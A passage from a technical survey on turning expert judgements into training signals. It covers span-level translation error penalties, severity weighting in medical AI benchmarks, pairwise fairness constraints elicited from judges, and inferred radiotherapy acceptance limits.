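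The product of probabilities matters because an expert who marks a span doesn't say which part is wrong. Suppose the system splits "disguise" into "dis" and "guise". It gives "dis" a probability of 0.5 after "a blessing in", then gives "guise" 0.98 after "dis". The mistake is "dis", since "guise" is the sensible way to finish the word. A separate loss on each token would penalize "guise" most, because its probability is higher.

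When the loss is computed on the whole span, p_span is 0.49 and the loss for a major error is about 3.4. Lowering the probability of "dis" to 0.1 reduces the loss to about 0.5, even if the probability of "guise" doesn't change. Training tends to arrive at this solution by itself, because the gradient on a token's score, before scores are converted into probabilities, is proportional to one minus the token's probability. This factor is 0.5 for "dis" and 0.02 for "guise", so the gradient is 25 times larger for "dis".

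Zhang and colleagues tested TWA on two systems with 602 million parameters each, one for English to German and one for Chinese to English. They had about 28,000 marked translations for the first and 31,000 for the second, roughly ten for each source text. They compared TWA with four alternatives:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitates all the translations and ignores the marks.
- Filtered SFT imitates only the translations without errors.
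- Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of translations in which one has the better total MQM score.
- A whole-sentence version of TWA penalises the entire translation if it contains any error.

The table shows results when the training data also included human reference translations. The scores come from MetricX, a program for evaluating translations, and lower scores are better.

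| Training | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base system | 4.203 | 4.938 |
| SFT | 3.159 | 4.094 |
| DPO | 3.564 | 4.063 |
| Filtered SFT | 2.950 | 4.004 |
| Whole-sentence penalty | 3.158 | 3.993 |
| TWA | 2.882 | 3.965 |

For German, TWA was significantly better than every alternative. For Chinese, it was always in the best group, sometimes with other methods. DPO and the whole-sentence penalty both use the marks, but only to judge the sentence as a whole, and neither reliably beat SFT, which ignores the marks. The system apparently gains little from learning that a sentence is bad unless it also learns where the errors are.

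How much did severity contribute? Zhang and colleagues added the parts of TWA one at a time, using only the systems' translations. For German, SFT scored 3.573. Leaving error tokens out of the loss improved this to 3.488, and adding the penalty on error spans improved it to 3.325. Ignoring the text after the first error brought it to 2.944, which accounts for more than half of the total gain and doesn't use severity at all. (For Chinese, that last step made no real difference.)

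They also tried a different penalty, log p_span, which has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering the probability of a span that is already very unlikely. With this penalty, the German score was only 3.477. They report no run in which all errors had the same weight. Their results are good evidence for marking the location of errors, but don't show how much the weights of 0.1, 1 and 5 add.

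MetricX was trained on the same MQM marks as TWA, so its scores might be biased towards TWA. COMET, a second scoring program that was not trained on those marks, ranked the top methods in the same order for German. No translators judged the final output.

### Rewards from an automatic marker

TWA needs translations that people have already marked. Ramos and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which the system writes new translations during training and gets a reward for each. Nobody could mark all of these by hand, so the marks come from xCOMET, a program that predicts error spans and their severities. A severity map then assigns a reward to every token, depending on whether it is correct or lies inside a minor, major or critical error. In the simplest version, training maximises the average of

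Σₜ Rₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

over the translations that the system writes, where x is the source text, yₜ is a token and Rₜ is its reward. A positive reward makes the token more likely in that position, and a negative one makes it less likely. For their main experiments, Ramos and colleagues use PPO, a version that compares rewards with their expected level and limits the size of each update.

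They tried five maps on English-to-French translation with NLLB, a translation model from Meta. The last column gives the score on COMET-22, a later version of COMET where higher is better.

| Severity map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| MQM in reverse | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
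| Their own | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Their own in reverse | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

Ordinary fine-tuning had already reached 86.01, so rewards with the MQM weights gained nothing on this measure. The weights that researchers use to score translations were therefore poor weights for training, at least in this one comparison on one language pair. Ramos and colleagues credit their own map's success to its gradual steps, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the reversed version has steps of the same sizes and did no better than fine-tuning. Two other differences between their map and MQM may matter. Their map has only positive rewards, and its largest step is the 4 points between correct text and a minor error, while major and critical errors are 1 point apart. MQM puts 1 point between correct text and a minor error, and 20 between major and critical errors.

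Mistakes by the automatic marker could be part of the reason. If it wrongly marks a good phrase as critical, the MQM map gives the phrase a reward of −25, while their own map gives it 1 instead of 8. Such markers can be unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues built one from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, only 14% of the characters it marked were in spans that translators had also marked, and it found only 29% of the characters that the translators marked. Those figures don't measure the accuracy of xCOMET, a different program that won a 2023 competition between translation metrics. But any false alarm distorts the reward more when the severity weight is large.

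Positive rewards create a bias towards longer translations. Even a critical error earns 1 point, so every extra word raises the raw total. Ramos and colleagues say that the limit on updates helps to control this bias.

Training with a reward for each token generally led to higher scores on learned metrics than training with a single reward for the whole sentence. For English to German, token rewards raised NLLB's COMET-22 score from 87.10 to 88.27, and they improved two language models, Tower and Gemma. For English to French, however, a metric that counts matching characters fell from 67.59, the score after fine-tuning, to 60.07.

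The human evaluation was mixed. On 200 German test sentences, the two translators gave the token-level system 66.9 and 56.1, and the sentence-level system 66.8 and 57.6. On a second set with longer texts, the token-level version of Tower scored 2.3 points higher, and its advantage was larger for longer passages. The evidence for token-level rewards is therefore strongest for long texts, where a single score gives little information about where the errors are.

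Marking errors has become more valuable because translation systems have improved. Zhang and colleagues note that many systems at WMT 2024 surpassed the human reference translations. Imitating those references can't improve such a system much, but an expert can still point out its errors. The same is true of medical advice, and researchers have recently made several attempts to weight errors there by severity.

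### Where the medical weights come from

NOHARM is a test of the medical advice language models give. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built it from 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Across these cases, they listed 4,249 actions a doctor might consider, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A low rating means the action would harm the patient, and a high rating means leaving it out would. A model can make an error of commission, by recommending a harmful action, or an error of omission, by failing to recommend a necessary one.

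The three physicians' ratings were concordant, meaning within a three-point range such as 7, 8 and 9, on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. Ratings above 7 are for actions whose omission would do at least moderate harm, so concordant physicians may still disagree about whether an omission would do that much harm. The ratings were closer than this, for example 8, 8 and 9, on 84% of the actions. Wu and colleagues handle the remaining disagreement by counting an error as severe only if all the raters call it severe, and otherwise downgrading it to moderate.

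A 2026 version of NOHARM weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. One dissenting physician can therefore reduce the weight of an error from 24 to 8. Wu and colleagues chose these weights, not the physicians. They searched a grid of possible weights and, for each combination, measured how much the ranking of the models changed when the weights moved one step on the grid. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, and took the lowest weights that reached 0.95.

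This search protects the ranking from small changes in the weights, which is sensible when nobody knows the right ones. It is not evidence that physicians consider a severe harm 24 times as bad as a mild one. It may also favour high ratios. If the grid is evenly spaced, moving a weight from 2 to 3 raises it by half, but moving it from 8 to 9 raises it by only an eighth, so rankings are steadier where the weights are large. Taking the lowest weights that pass the test limits this tendency.

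Weighting severe harm more heavily also increases the penalty for omissions relative to wrong recommendations. In the original study of 31 models, omissions made up about half of all harmful errors but 76.6% of the severe ones.

In HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of answers to health questions, physicians write the criteria for a good answer and decide how many points each criterion is worth. If a physician gives 8 points for telling a patient to call an ambulance and 2 for explaining the likely cause, the ratio of 4 is her own judgement, and a colleague can read it and object. But two physicians may use the points as differently as the two translators used their scale.

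Developers can also attach weights to diseases. Du, Yang and Li (2025), in *RadHiera*, train a model to write reports on chest X-rays. Part of its reward compares the conditions named in the report's conclusion with those in a radiologist's report:

Σ_c w_c (TP_c − FN_c − FP_c)

For each condition c, TP_c is 1 if both reports include it, FN_c is 1 if the model's report wrongly omits it, and FP_c is 1 if the model's report wrongly includes it. The weight w_c is larger for critical conditions such as a collapsed lung. Du and colleagues don't give the values of the weights or describe asking radiologists for them.

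A larger w_c puts more emphasis on avoiding both misses and false alarms for that condition, without changing the balance between them. If the chance that the radiologist's report names the condition is p, naming it has an expected reward of (2p − 1)w_c and leaving it out has one of −p·w_c. Naming it is better whenever p is above 1/3, whatever the weight. This threshold treats a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm, for a collapsed lung and a trivial finding alike. A radiologist who thinks that missing a collapsed lung is twenty times worse than a false alarm would need separate weights for FN and FP.

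Removing this part of the reward lowered the model's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and invented findings, from 0.394 to 0.368 on a large public dataset. Because the test removed the whole part, it doesn't show whether unequal weights worked better than equal ones would have. Du and colleagues also don't report separate results for the critical conditions.

The weights in Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues (2026), in *MedUPS*, belong to qualities of an answer. They train language models to predict the next step in unusual medical cases, such as which test to order. Another language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it is correct, specific, grounded in the case and complete, and the reward is

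(3 · correct + specific + 2 · grounded + complete) / 14

Ben Shoham and colleagues fixed these weights in advance to favour correctness and evidence. They say they never varied the weights and don't know how much the results depend on them. The results might depend on them, because a correct answer that is vague, ungrounded and incomplete gets 6/14, the same score as a wrong answer that is specific and grounded but incomplete. Raising the weight on correctness from 3 to 4 would break this tie in favour of the correct answer. Training on the reward raised the accuracy of their largest model from 55.2% to 66.7%, but another language model judged this accuracy too, and no clinician helped build the data.

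A rule can also replace the experts' grades. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) insert errors into chains of medical reasoning and calculate each error's severity from how much of the chain it disrupts and how critical the affected step is for safety. Physicians reviewed whether the steps were wrong. On a sample of 5,763 steps, pairs of physicians agreed 84.7% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.69. Together these figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the steps. The physicians therefore agreed fairly well on whether an error was present, but this is not evidence about severity. The rule put 97.3% of the test cases in the top two of its four grades, so it does little to separate mild errors from serious ones.

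### Ten mild errors or one severe error

Suppose program A makes ten mild errors and program B makes one severe error. Everyone agrees on the marks, and only the severity weights change.

| Weights for mild, moderate and severe | Program A | Program B | Better program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 8, 24 | 10 | 24 | A |
| 1, 3, 5 | 10 | 5 | B |

The programs' ranking reverses when the weight for severe errors passes 10. Both sets of weights treat severe errors as worse than moderate ones and moderate errors as worse than mild ones, as the experts did, so we can't tell from the experts' marks alone which program is better. If a developer uses the same totals for training, the choice of weights will determine whether training favours a program that sometimes makes a serious mistake or one that often makes small ones.

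The result also depends on how a test adds up the errors. The first version of NOHARM capped the harm in each case at the weight of one severe error. If all ten mild errors were in one case, this cap would reduce program A's total under the second set of weights from 10 to 5, and the two programs would tie.

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights at all. If n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of mild, moderate and severe errors, we can rearrange the total as

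w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ = w₁(n₁ + n₂ + n₃) + (w₂ − w₁)(n₂ + n₃) + (w₃ − w₂)n₃

If the weights are positive and rise with severity, the multipliers on the right are never negative. A program with fewer errors in total, fewer that are at least moderate, and fewer that are severe will therefore score better under any such weights. A developer can compare these three counts before debating the ratios between weights. The counts don't settle which of programs A and B is better, because A has fewer severe errors but more errors in total.

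The weight for moderate errors deserves as much attention as the weight for severe ones. A program might make 150 mild, 100 moderate and 15 severe errors, all within the ranges that Wu and colleagues found for models over 100 cases. With weights of 1, 8 and 24, the moderate errors contribute 800 of the 1,310 points, more than twice as much as the severe ones. If physicians settled only the ratio between mild and severe harm, most of this program's total would still depend on the moderate weight.

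When the order does depend on the weights, the developer needs more information from the experts. The developer could infer the ratio from doctors' decisions, as in the last section, or ask doctors how many mild errors they would accept to avoid a severe one. To choose between programs A and B, the developer only needs to know whether the ratio is more or less than ten.

### Severe errors and severe cases

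The severity of an error is different from the severity of a patient's case. A spelling mistake in otherwise correct advice to someone with chest pain is a trivial error in a critical case. Recommending a drug to someone who has a cold and is allergic to that drug is a dangerous error in a mild case. NOHARM's physicians rate each action for a particular patient, so their ratings can reflect both the action and the patient's condition. A weight based only on how ill the patient is would be the same for a spelling mistake as for dangerous advice to that patient.

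Alansary, Mohamed and Hamdi (2026), in *Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation*, use this second kind of weight. They fine-tune ten Arabic language models on 32,000 patients' questions and the answers that health professionals gave. A classifier reads each question and estimates the probabilities that the case is non-critical, neutral or critical. The loss on every token of the answer is then multiplied by

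w = α · p(non-critical) + β · p(neutral) + γ · p(critical)

In the balanced setting, α, β and γ are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. No expert judges the models' errors here. The weight determines how much the model learns from each patient, but it is the same for every word in an answer, whether that word is the name of a drug or "the", so all mistakes in one answer count equally.

The estimates of patients' severity are uncertain because the classifier is right only about 52% of the time. Alansary and colleagues use its full probabilities instead of a single label to soften the effect of its mistakes, but this also makes the weights nearly equal. In their examples, a question about a lump in the neck, which could be a tumour, has a 36% chance of being critical and gets a weight of 1.02. That is only 7% more than the weight of 0.955 for a question about inflamed gums, which has a 28% chance of being critical.

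The reported gains are much larger than one would expect from such weights. One model, AraGPT2-Medium, scored 60.14% after ordinary fine-tuning, 60.48% with a milder setting, 67.18% with the balanced setting and 60.55% with a stronger one. For the neck lump, the weights in these three settings are 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03. If the examples are typical, such small changes seem unlikely to raise the score by almost seven points and then lower it by about as much, so some other difference between the training runs may be responsible. Alansary and colleagues also don't say what the percentages measure, so a higher score may mean that a model makes fewer dangerous mistakes with critical patients, or only that its answers look more like the professionals' own.

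## Fairness judgements about pairs of people

Unfairness often becomes visible only when we compare two decisions. If a bank's program refuses Alice a loan, the refusal may look reasonable until we learn that the program approved Bob, whose finances are no better than hers. An expert who objects has judged a pair of predictions, and the developer has to work out what the objection means for all the other applicants.

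### Who counts as similar

In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, the requirement that a program treat similar people similarly. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, restates it as a limit on how much the treatment of two people may differ. Suppose a program makes partly random decisions and gives person x a favourable one with probability h(x). For every two people x and x′, it must satisfy

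|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

where d is a similarity metric, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how different two people are for the task at hand. If d is 0.1 for Alice and Bob, their chances of a loan may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

Group statistics don't offer this protection, because a bank can approve the same share of men and women and still treat one woman worse than a man with the same record. But the definition is only as good as d, and experts find d very hard to specify. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) gives the example of a recruiter who knows that successful researchers in programming languages tend to have fewer citations than successful researchers in machine learning. She can recognise when candidates from the two fields are equally strong, but she would struggle to turn this knowledge into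 a formula.

Researchers therefore ask for verdicts on particular pairs. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the 2018 US Open final, in which an umpire penalised Serena Williams for what she said to him. The tennis player James Blake tweeted that he had said worse without being penalised. He made it clear that Williams should have been treated at least as well as he was, without offering a theory of fair umpiring. Such a verdict is also more concrete than the choice between two whole programs that metric elicitation requires.

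### From verdicts to constraints

Jung and colleagues show a judge two people, A and B, and offer four answers:

| Answer | Constraint on the program |
|---|---|
| Treat A and B the same | h(A) = h(B) |
| Treat A as well as B, or better | h(A) ≥ h(B) |
| Treat B as well as A, or better | h(B) ≥ h(A) |
| No constraint | None |

A judgement that one person should be treated at least as well as the other gives one constraint, and a judgement that they should be treated equally gives two, one in each direction. Judges don't have to agree with each other or individually follow a consistent metric.

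Requiring the program to satisfy every verdict exactly would usually cost too much accuracy, so Jung and colleagues add two kinds of slack. Let wᵢⱼ be the share of judges who think that person j should do at least as well as person i, and let m be the number of ordered pairs that the judges saw. The developer then solves

minimise the error rate of h, subject to

h(xᵢ) − h(xⱼ) ≤ γ + αᵢⱼ for every pair, and

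Σ wᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ / m ≤ η

The developer tolerates a difference of up to γ for any pair. The algorithm chooses αᵢⱼ, the excess over γ that it allows for one pair, and η limits the weighted average of these excesses.

In one example, an umpire is lenient with Williams 50% of the time, with Blake 80% and with John McEnroe 90%. Half the judges say that Williams should do as well as Blake, and 70% say that she should do as well as McEnroe. With six ordered pairs and γ = 0, the average is (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4)/6, or about 0.072, which is just over a limit of 0.07. Because of the weights, breaking a constraint adds less to the average if few judges support it. But if η is zero, a single judge's verdict is enough to bind the program.

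A program that treats everyone identically satisfies every constraint, so the constraints can always be met, even when the judges contradict each other. Such a program resembles the one that avoids missing tumours by flagging every slide. Jung and colleagues accept this because they ask only about relative treatment and leave correctness to the rest of the loss. They recall the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said the police had treated him unjustly but not unfairly, because they hit him without provocation but were doing the same to everyone else.

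Exact constraints can also affect pairs that the judge never considered. Suppose she says that a 20-year-old and a 30-year-old with the same record deserve equal treatment, and says the same of the 30-year-old and a 40-year-old. Without any tolerance, the program must also treat the 20-year-old and the 40-year-old equally, although she might have objected to that. With a tolerance of γ for each pair, the treatment of the 20-year-old and the 40-year-old may differ by up to 2γ.

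### A learner and an auditor

To solve the problem, Jung and colleagues set up a game between two algorithms. Each constraint gets a Lagrange multiplier, λᵢⱼ for a pair and τ for the overall budget, and the two players compete over the total

error + Σ λᵢⱼ (h(xᵢ) − h(xⱼ) − αᵢⱼ − γ) + τ (Σ wᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ / m − η)

The learner chooses h and the excesses αᵢⱼ to make this small, and the auditor chooses the multipliers to make it large. They play many rounds:

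1. The auditor shifts weight towards the pairs whose constraints the learner has broken most, and raises τ if the excesses have gone over budget.
2. The learner converts the multipliers into a cost for each person. Giving person i the favourable decision costs an extra Σⱼ (λᵢⱼ − λⱼᵢ), which is high if i has done better than people who should do at least as well, and negative if i is the one who has lost out.
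3. The learner trains the best classifier for these costs, and the next round begins.

The final program randomly picks one of the classifiers from all the rounds for each decision. Verdicts about pairs become costs on individual people, so the learner only needs an ordinary method for cost-sensitive training.

Random choice also makes penalties work on the cosine problem in the first section, where they could at most make the two extremes, 0 and π/2, tie. A coin toss between these extremes has an average sin x of 0.5, exactly the limit, and an average loss of 0.5, compared with 0.87 at the best single point, π/6. Once a program can mix classifiers, the total of loss and penalties is linear in the mixture, and the best mixture and the right multipliers form an equilibrium. However, the constraints then apply only to probabilities, so two people with equal chances of bail can still get opposite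 decisions. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a looser reading of what the judges meant.

They prove that the final error is within 2ν of the best possible after

((2C_λ √(log n) + C_τ) / ν)²

rounds, where n is the number of people and C_λ and C_τ cap the multipliers. With 5,829 people, caps of 20 and ν = 0.05, this is about 7.6 million rounds, and a pair could still exceed its limit by 0.055. The proof also assumes that the learner finds the best classifier in every round, which is computationally hard in the worst case. In the experiments, a standard heuristic took the place of this perfect learner, and 1,000 rounds were typically enough.

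### What holds for pairs nobody judged

The judges see only a sample of pairs, so Jung and colleagues prove two results about new people. For accuracy, the gap between the error rate on the training data and the error rate in the population is at most of the order of

√((v + log(1/δ)) / n)

with probability 1 − δ. Here v is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the classifiers are. This is the standard bound, and the fairness constraints don't affect it.

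The fairness result is about the loss on an ordered pair of people, w · max(0, h(x) − h(x′) − γ). This is the amount, if any, by which the difference in treatment exceeds γ, multiplied by the share of judges who would object. Suppose the n people are independent random draws from a population, and the judged pairs are random draws from among those people. With enough people and pairs, the average loss on the judged pairs will, with high probability, be close to the average loss on pairs of new people from the same population.

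This doesn't protect any particular pair. A program could refuse everyone in a group making up 1% of the population and approve everyone else, even though every judge would want the two groups treated alike. Only about 1% of random ordered pairs have an approved person first and a refused person second, so the average loss would be about 0.01.

The sampling assumption also excludes the most natural kind of feedback, which is a complaint about a case that seems wrong. Blake spoke up about a pair of players because their case struck him as wrong, not because the pair was drawn at random. A developer who collects such complaints can't apply the theorem to them.

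The theorem also does not give useful numbers at realistic sizes. For a linear rule with nine features, v is 10, and the formula requires more than six billion people and over 170 million judged pairs to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1. Bounds like this are usually very loose, so the true gap may be small with far less data, but confirming that would require measuring it on new pairs. Jung and colleagues report results only for their training data.

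### Forty-three students and the COMPAS data

Jung and colleagues used records from COMPAS, a tool that helps American judges decide on bail by predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The data covered 5,829 defendants from Broward County, Florida, of whom 46% were arrested again within two years. The researchers recruited 43 undergraduates and showed each of them 50 random pairs of defendants, with their age, sex, race, criminal history and current charge but not what happened later. The students said whether the two defendants should get the same prediction. They couldn't say how the two should be ordered, so the study tested only half of the framework. The students also weren't people whom COMPAS affects, and Jung and colleagues warn against drawing policy conclusions from their answers.

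Jung and colleagues trained a separate program on each student's constraints, with η = 0, and varied γ from 1, which imposes no constraint, to 0, which requires identical predictions for every pair the student marked as equal. Without constraints, the error rate was 0.32. For some students, the program became much fairer by their own standard with only a slight increase in error. For others, the error rose almost linearly as γ fell, which is no better than mixing the most accurate program with random guesses. The worst error was 0.5, although predicting that nobody will reoffend treats every pair alike and has an error of only 0.46. The heuristic learner may have missed that solution.

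At γ = 0.3, students who had marked more pairs generally got less accurate programs, with a correlation of 0.69. But among students with about 16 constraints each, the error still varied by nearly 8 percentage points, so which pairs a student chose also mattered. The number of constraints between a defendant who reoffended and one who didn't was a weaker predictor of error, with a correlation of 0.49, even though one might expect those constraints to be the ones that reduce accuracy.

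Jung and colleagues then combined all 1,432 constraints into one panel. With γ = 0, the program could match the unconstrained error of 0.32 if the average constraint was violated by about 25%. They conclude that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty. We could equally say that the panel had no influence on accuracy at a budget of 25%, because the developer could have got the same error by ignoring the panel.

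The study shows that the students' constraints differed greatly in how much they reduced accuracy, but not how often two students would disagree about the same defendants. The students judged 2,150 random pairs out of about 17 million, so it is unlikely that any two of them saw the same one. The weights wᵢⱼ are supposed to reflect the level of support for each constraint, but these judgements give almost no information about it. A developer who wants to use these weights should give all the judges a common set of pairs.

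### Learning the similarity metric first

Ilvento tries to recover d itself, so that every pair has a limit, including pairs nobody has judged. She assumes a fair-minded "arbiter" who can answer easy questions, such as whether A is more similar to B or to C, and hard ones, such as how far apart A and B are on a scale from 0 to 1. The aim is to ask few hard questions.

Her method starts from the fact that individual fairness is safe as long as the estimated distances are never too large. If the estimate is too small, the program treats two people more alike than it has to, which doesn't break the definition. To get a safe estimate, she picks a representative person r and uses

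|d(r, x) − d(r, y)|

which can't exceed d(x, y), by the triangle inequality. If x is 0.2 from r and y is 0.5 from r, the estimate is 0.3, while the true distance could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The arbiter's easy answers are enough to sort everyone by distance from r, and a few hard answers then attach numbers to the sorted list. For 1,000 people, sorting takes on the order of 10,000 easy questions, which is a lot of work for one arbiter.

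An estimate based on one representative can also miss large differences. If x and y are both 0.4 from r, the estimate is 0, though they could be 0.8 apart. Ilvento therefore combines several representatives and takes the largest estimate for each pair. Errors that are safe under the definition may still be bad in practice. She describes a tax system that treats the richest and poorest people the same and the middle class differently. Most people would consider this unfair, even though it satisfies a metric that fails to separate rich from poor.

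To cover new people, the developer trains classifiers to predict whether someone is within a given distance of r. Ilvento assumes that this is possible and doesn't test it on data. She calls automation in sensitive settings "a privilege and not a right", and suggests that the decision may need a human if the arbiters agree but the classifiers can't reproduce their answers.

*An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2019) tested whether algorithms can learn a fairness metric from people's answers. Wang and colleagues recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the answers of the 20 who passed their quality checks. Each participant rated how likely 200 defendants were to reoffend, from 1 to 5, and decided whether to grant them bail. Three algorithms then learned metrics from 140 of the defendants, on the assumption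 that defendants with closer ratings are more similar. Wang and colleagues tested the metrics on the other 60.

The learned metrics were only slightly better than plain distance between the defendants' features at predicting a rating from the five nearest defendants. They were significantly better at deciding which of two defendants was closer to a third. Wang and colleagues also trained one of the algorithms on the scores of the COMPAS tool. Compared with plain distance, it reduced the share of wrong comparisons from 40% to 38% when any difference in score counted, and from 31% to 29% in the easiest test. The reported ranges overlap in every test, so these figures don't support their statement that it beat plain distance "by a large margin". A developer who used such a metric would get a limit for every pair of defendants, but many of the limits would contradict the scores the metric was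 trained on.

These ratings also probably do not express fairness. The participants estimated risk, and they earned a bonus for each bail decision that matched what the defendant later did, so they had a reason to aim for accuracy. Equal ratings did not imply equal treatment either. Among defendants they rated extremely likely to reoffend, one participant granted bail to 76.5% and another to none.

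Lahoti and colleagues reach new people without estimating distances. They draw a fairness graph, in which a line connects two people who deserve the same treatment, and then learn a new description z of each person by minimising

(1 − μ) Σ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² Aᵢⱼ + μ Σ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² Gᵢⱼ

Aᵢⱼ is large when two people have similar data, and Gᵢⱼ is 1 when the graph connects them. The number μ sets how much weight the graph gets, and a further condition stops the algorithm from giving everyone the same description. Each z is a fixed linear function of a person's data, so the developer can calculate it for people outside the graph and train any ordinary classifier on the result.

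They tested this by predicting which of about 2,000 American communities were violent, using a graph built from residents' star ratings of local safety. On new communities, the predictions for connected pairs had a consistency of 68%, where 100% means identical predictions for every connected pair. With only a tenth of the ratings, consistency was still 59%. The method thus generalised from fairly sparse judgements, but it lost some accuracy because the ratings and the crime records often disagreed. Consistency alone can mislead, since a program that accepts everyone scores 100%. In a test on synthetic data, a competing method got a high score in almost exactly this way, and its accuracy was close to chance.

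### Biased judges

All these methods enforce prejudiced judgements as firmly as fair ones. If a loan officer says that Bob should do at least as well as Alice because he expects women to leave their jobs, Jung and colleagues' algorithm will impose that constraint. A metric learned from the officer's judgements could apply the same prejudice to applicants he has never seen.

Jung and colleagues reply that researchers who choose a definition of fairness have biases too, and that the people affected and experts in the field are better placed to judge. Their algorithm can also combine the verdicts with statistical constraints, such as equal false alarm rates across groups. This could limit the damage from the loan officer, but it wouldn't remove his constraint.

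Ilvento assumes that the arbiter has no explicit biases, and suggests a check for unconscious ones, which she says isn't a complete solution. The system asks the arbiter whether something like race should matter to a judgement. If the arbiter says no, other arbiters judge the same case with as much information about race as possible removed, and a different answer signals a problem. She also proposes learning a separate metric for each arbiter, so that a developer can later replace one arbiter without starting again.

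For the COMPAS data, Lahoti and colleagues avoid comparisons between races because they believe historic bias would distort any judge's answers. They rank African-American defendants and all other defendants separately, then connect people at the same level in the two rankings. The rankings come from the COMPAS tool's scores, so no person judged any pair. The developers, rather than judges, chose the central rule that the riskiest tenth of one group deserves the same treatment as the riskiest tenth of the other, whatever their actual risks. Because the rule is stated openly, it is easier to debate than a bias hidden in thousands of verdicts.

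### Panels and continuing audits

Another response to bias is to use several judges. In *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, Bechavod and Roth (2022) let a panel audit a program's decisions, and a pair counts as unfair if the share of members who object reaches a chosen threshold. The threshold can be low enough that one objection is sufficient, or as high as 100%, which requires unanimity. The members' task is the same whatever the threshold, so the developer can collect their objections once and compare the accuracy at different thresholds.

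The choice of threshold strongly affects which mistakes the panel makes. Suppose each of five members wrongly objects to a fair decision 10% of the time, independently of the others. If any one member could veto a decision, the panel would reject 41% of fair decisions, compared with less than 1% under majority rule. But majority rule would also overrule a lone member who recognises a real injustice because she knows the affected group best. And no threshold will correct a prejudice that all five share, just as agreement among call workers couldn't show that they were right.

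Bechavod and Roth's panel works online, so people arrive in rounds and the program learns as it goes. Their method builds on earlier research with a single auditor, including *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020), in which the auditor reports at most one unfair pair per round and may change standards between rounds. Bechavod and Roth add a penalty to the loss for each reported pair, proportional to the difference in treatment. Their method also covers cases like a bank that learns whether applicants repay only if it approved them. In *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024), the auditor reports a table of all the pairs it finds unfair, including which person in each pair got the higher prediction.

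Bechavod and Roth prove that, over many rounds, the program's average error and unfairness approach those of the best fair program someone could have picked in hindsight. Unlike Jung and colleagues' theorem, this guarantee doesn't require the applicants to be a random sample. But it covers only the rounds the panel audits, so a bank that dismisses its panel after a year has no such guarantee for later applicants.

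## Limits learned from accepted and rejected outputs

The simplest judgement an expert can give is to accept or reject an output. Oncologists do this with radiotherapy plans and crowdworkers with a chatbot's answers, and someone who stops a robot mid-movement does much the same. A rejection suggests that the output crossed a limit, but it doesn't show which limit or where it lies.

### An oncologist's unwritten limits

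A radiotherapy plan sets the direction, shape and intensity of the beams. A planner tries to give the tumour enough radiation while sparing healthy organs such as the heart, then sends the plan to an oncologist, who accepts or rejects it. Hospitals have written guidelines, but oncologists accept some plans that break them and reject some that meet them. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi (2022), in *Learning Acceptability Criteria from Good and Bad Decisions*, try to infer the limits that oncologists actually apply, so that planners can get more plans accepted the first time.

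Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi use a form of inverse optimisation. Ordinary optimisation finds the best solution for a given objective and constraints. Inverse optimisation starts with solutions people have chosen and looks for an objective or constraints that would explain them. Most earlier work inferred the objective, but they assume that the objective f is known and infer the constraints.

A plan is a list x of measurements, such as the highest dose to the heart. If the constraints are linear, each has the form a · x ≥ b, and the algorithm looks for values of a and b that meet three conditions:

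- Every accepted plan satisfies every inferred constraint.
- Every rejected plan breaks at least one constraint.
- The best accepted plan, as measured by f, is an optimal solution under the constraints. (Mixtures of accepted plans also count here.)

These conditions extend the oncologist's judgements to plans she has never seen. The permitted region has to be convex, so if she has accepted two plans, any plan whose measurements lie between theirs is also acceptable. If she has rejected such a plan, no set of constraints fits her decisions. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi rule this out by assuming a rational expert and consistent data. But an oncologist may reasonably accept a dose for one patient and reject a lower one for another. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi criticise written guidelines for ignoring differences between patients, yet the limits they infer are also the same for every patient in the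 data.

The second condition makes the problem hard to solve, because the algorithm has to decide which constraint each rejected plan breaks. With ten constraints and 13 rejected plans, there are 10¹³ ways to pick one broken constraint per plan. The third condition adds equations that multiply unknown multipliers by the unknown values of a, so the problem is nonlinear even when every constraint is linear.

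Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi remove those equations by adding one constraint themselves. If x⁰ is the best accepted plan, they require

∇f(x⁰) · (x − x⁰) ≥ 0

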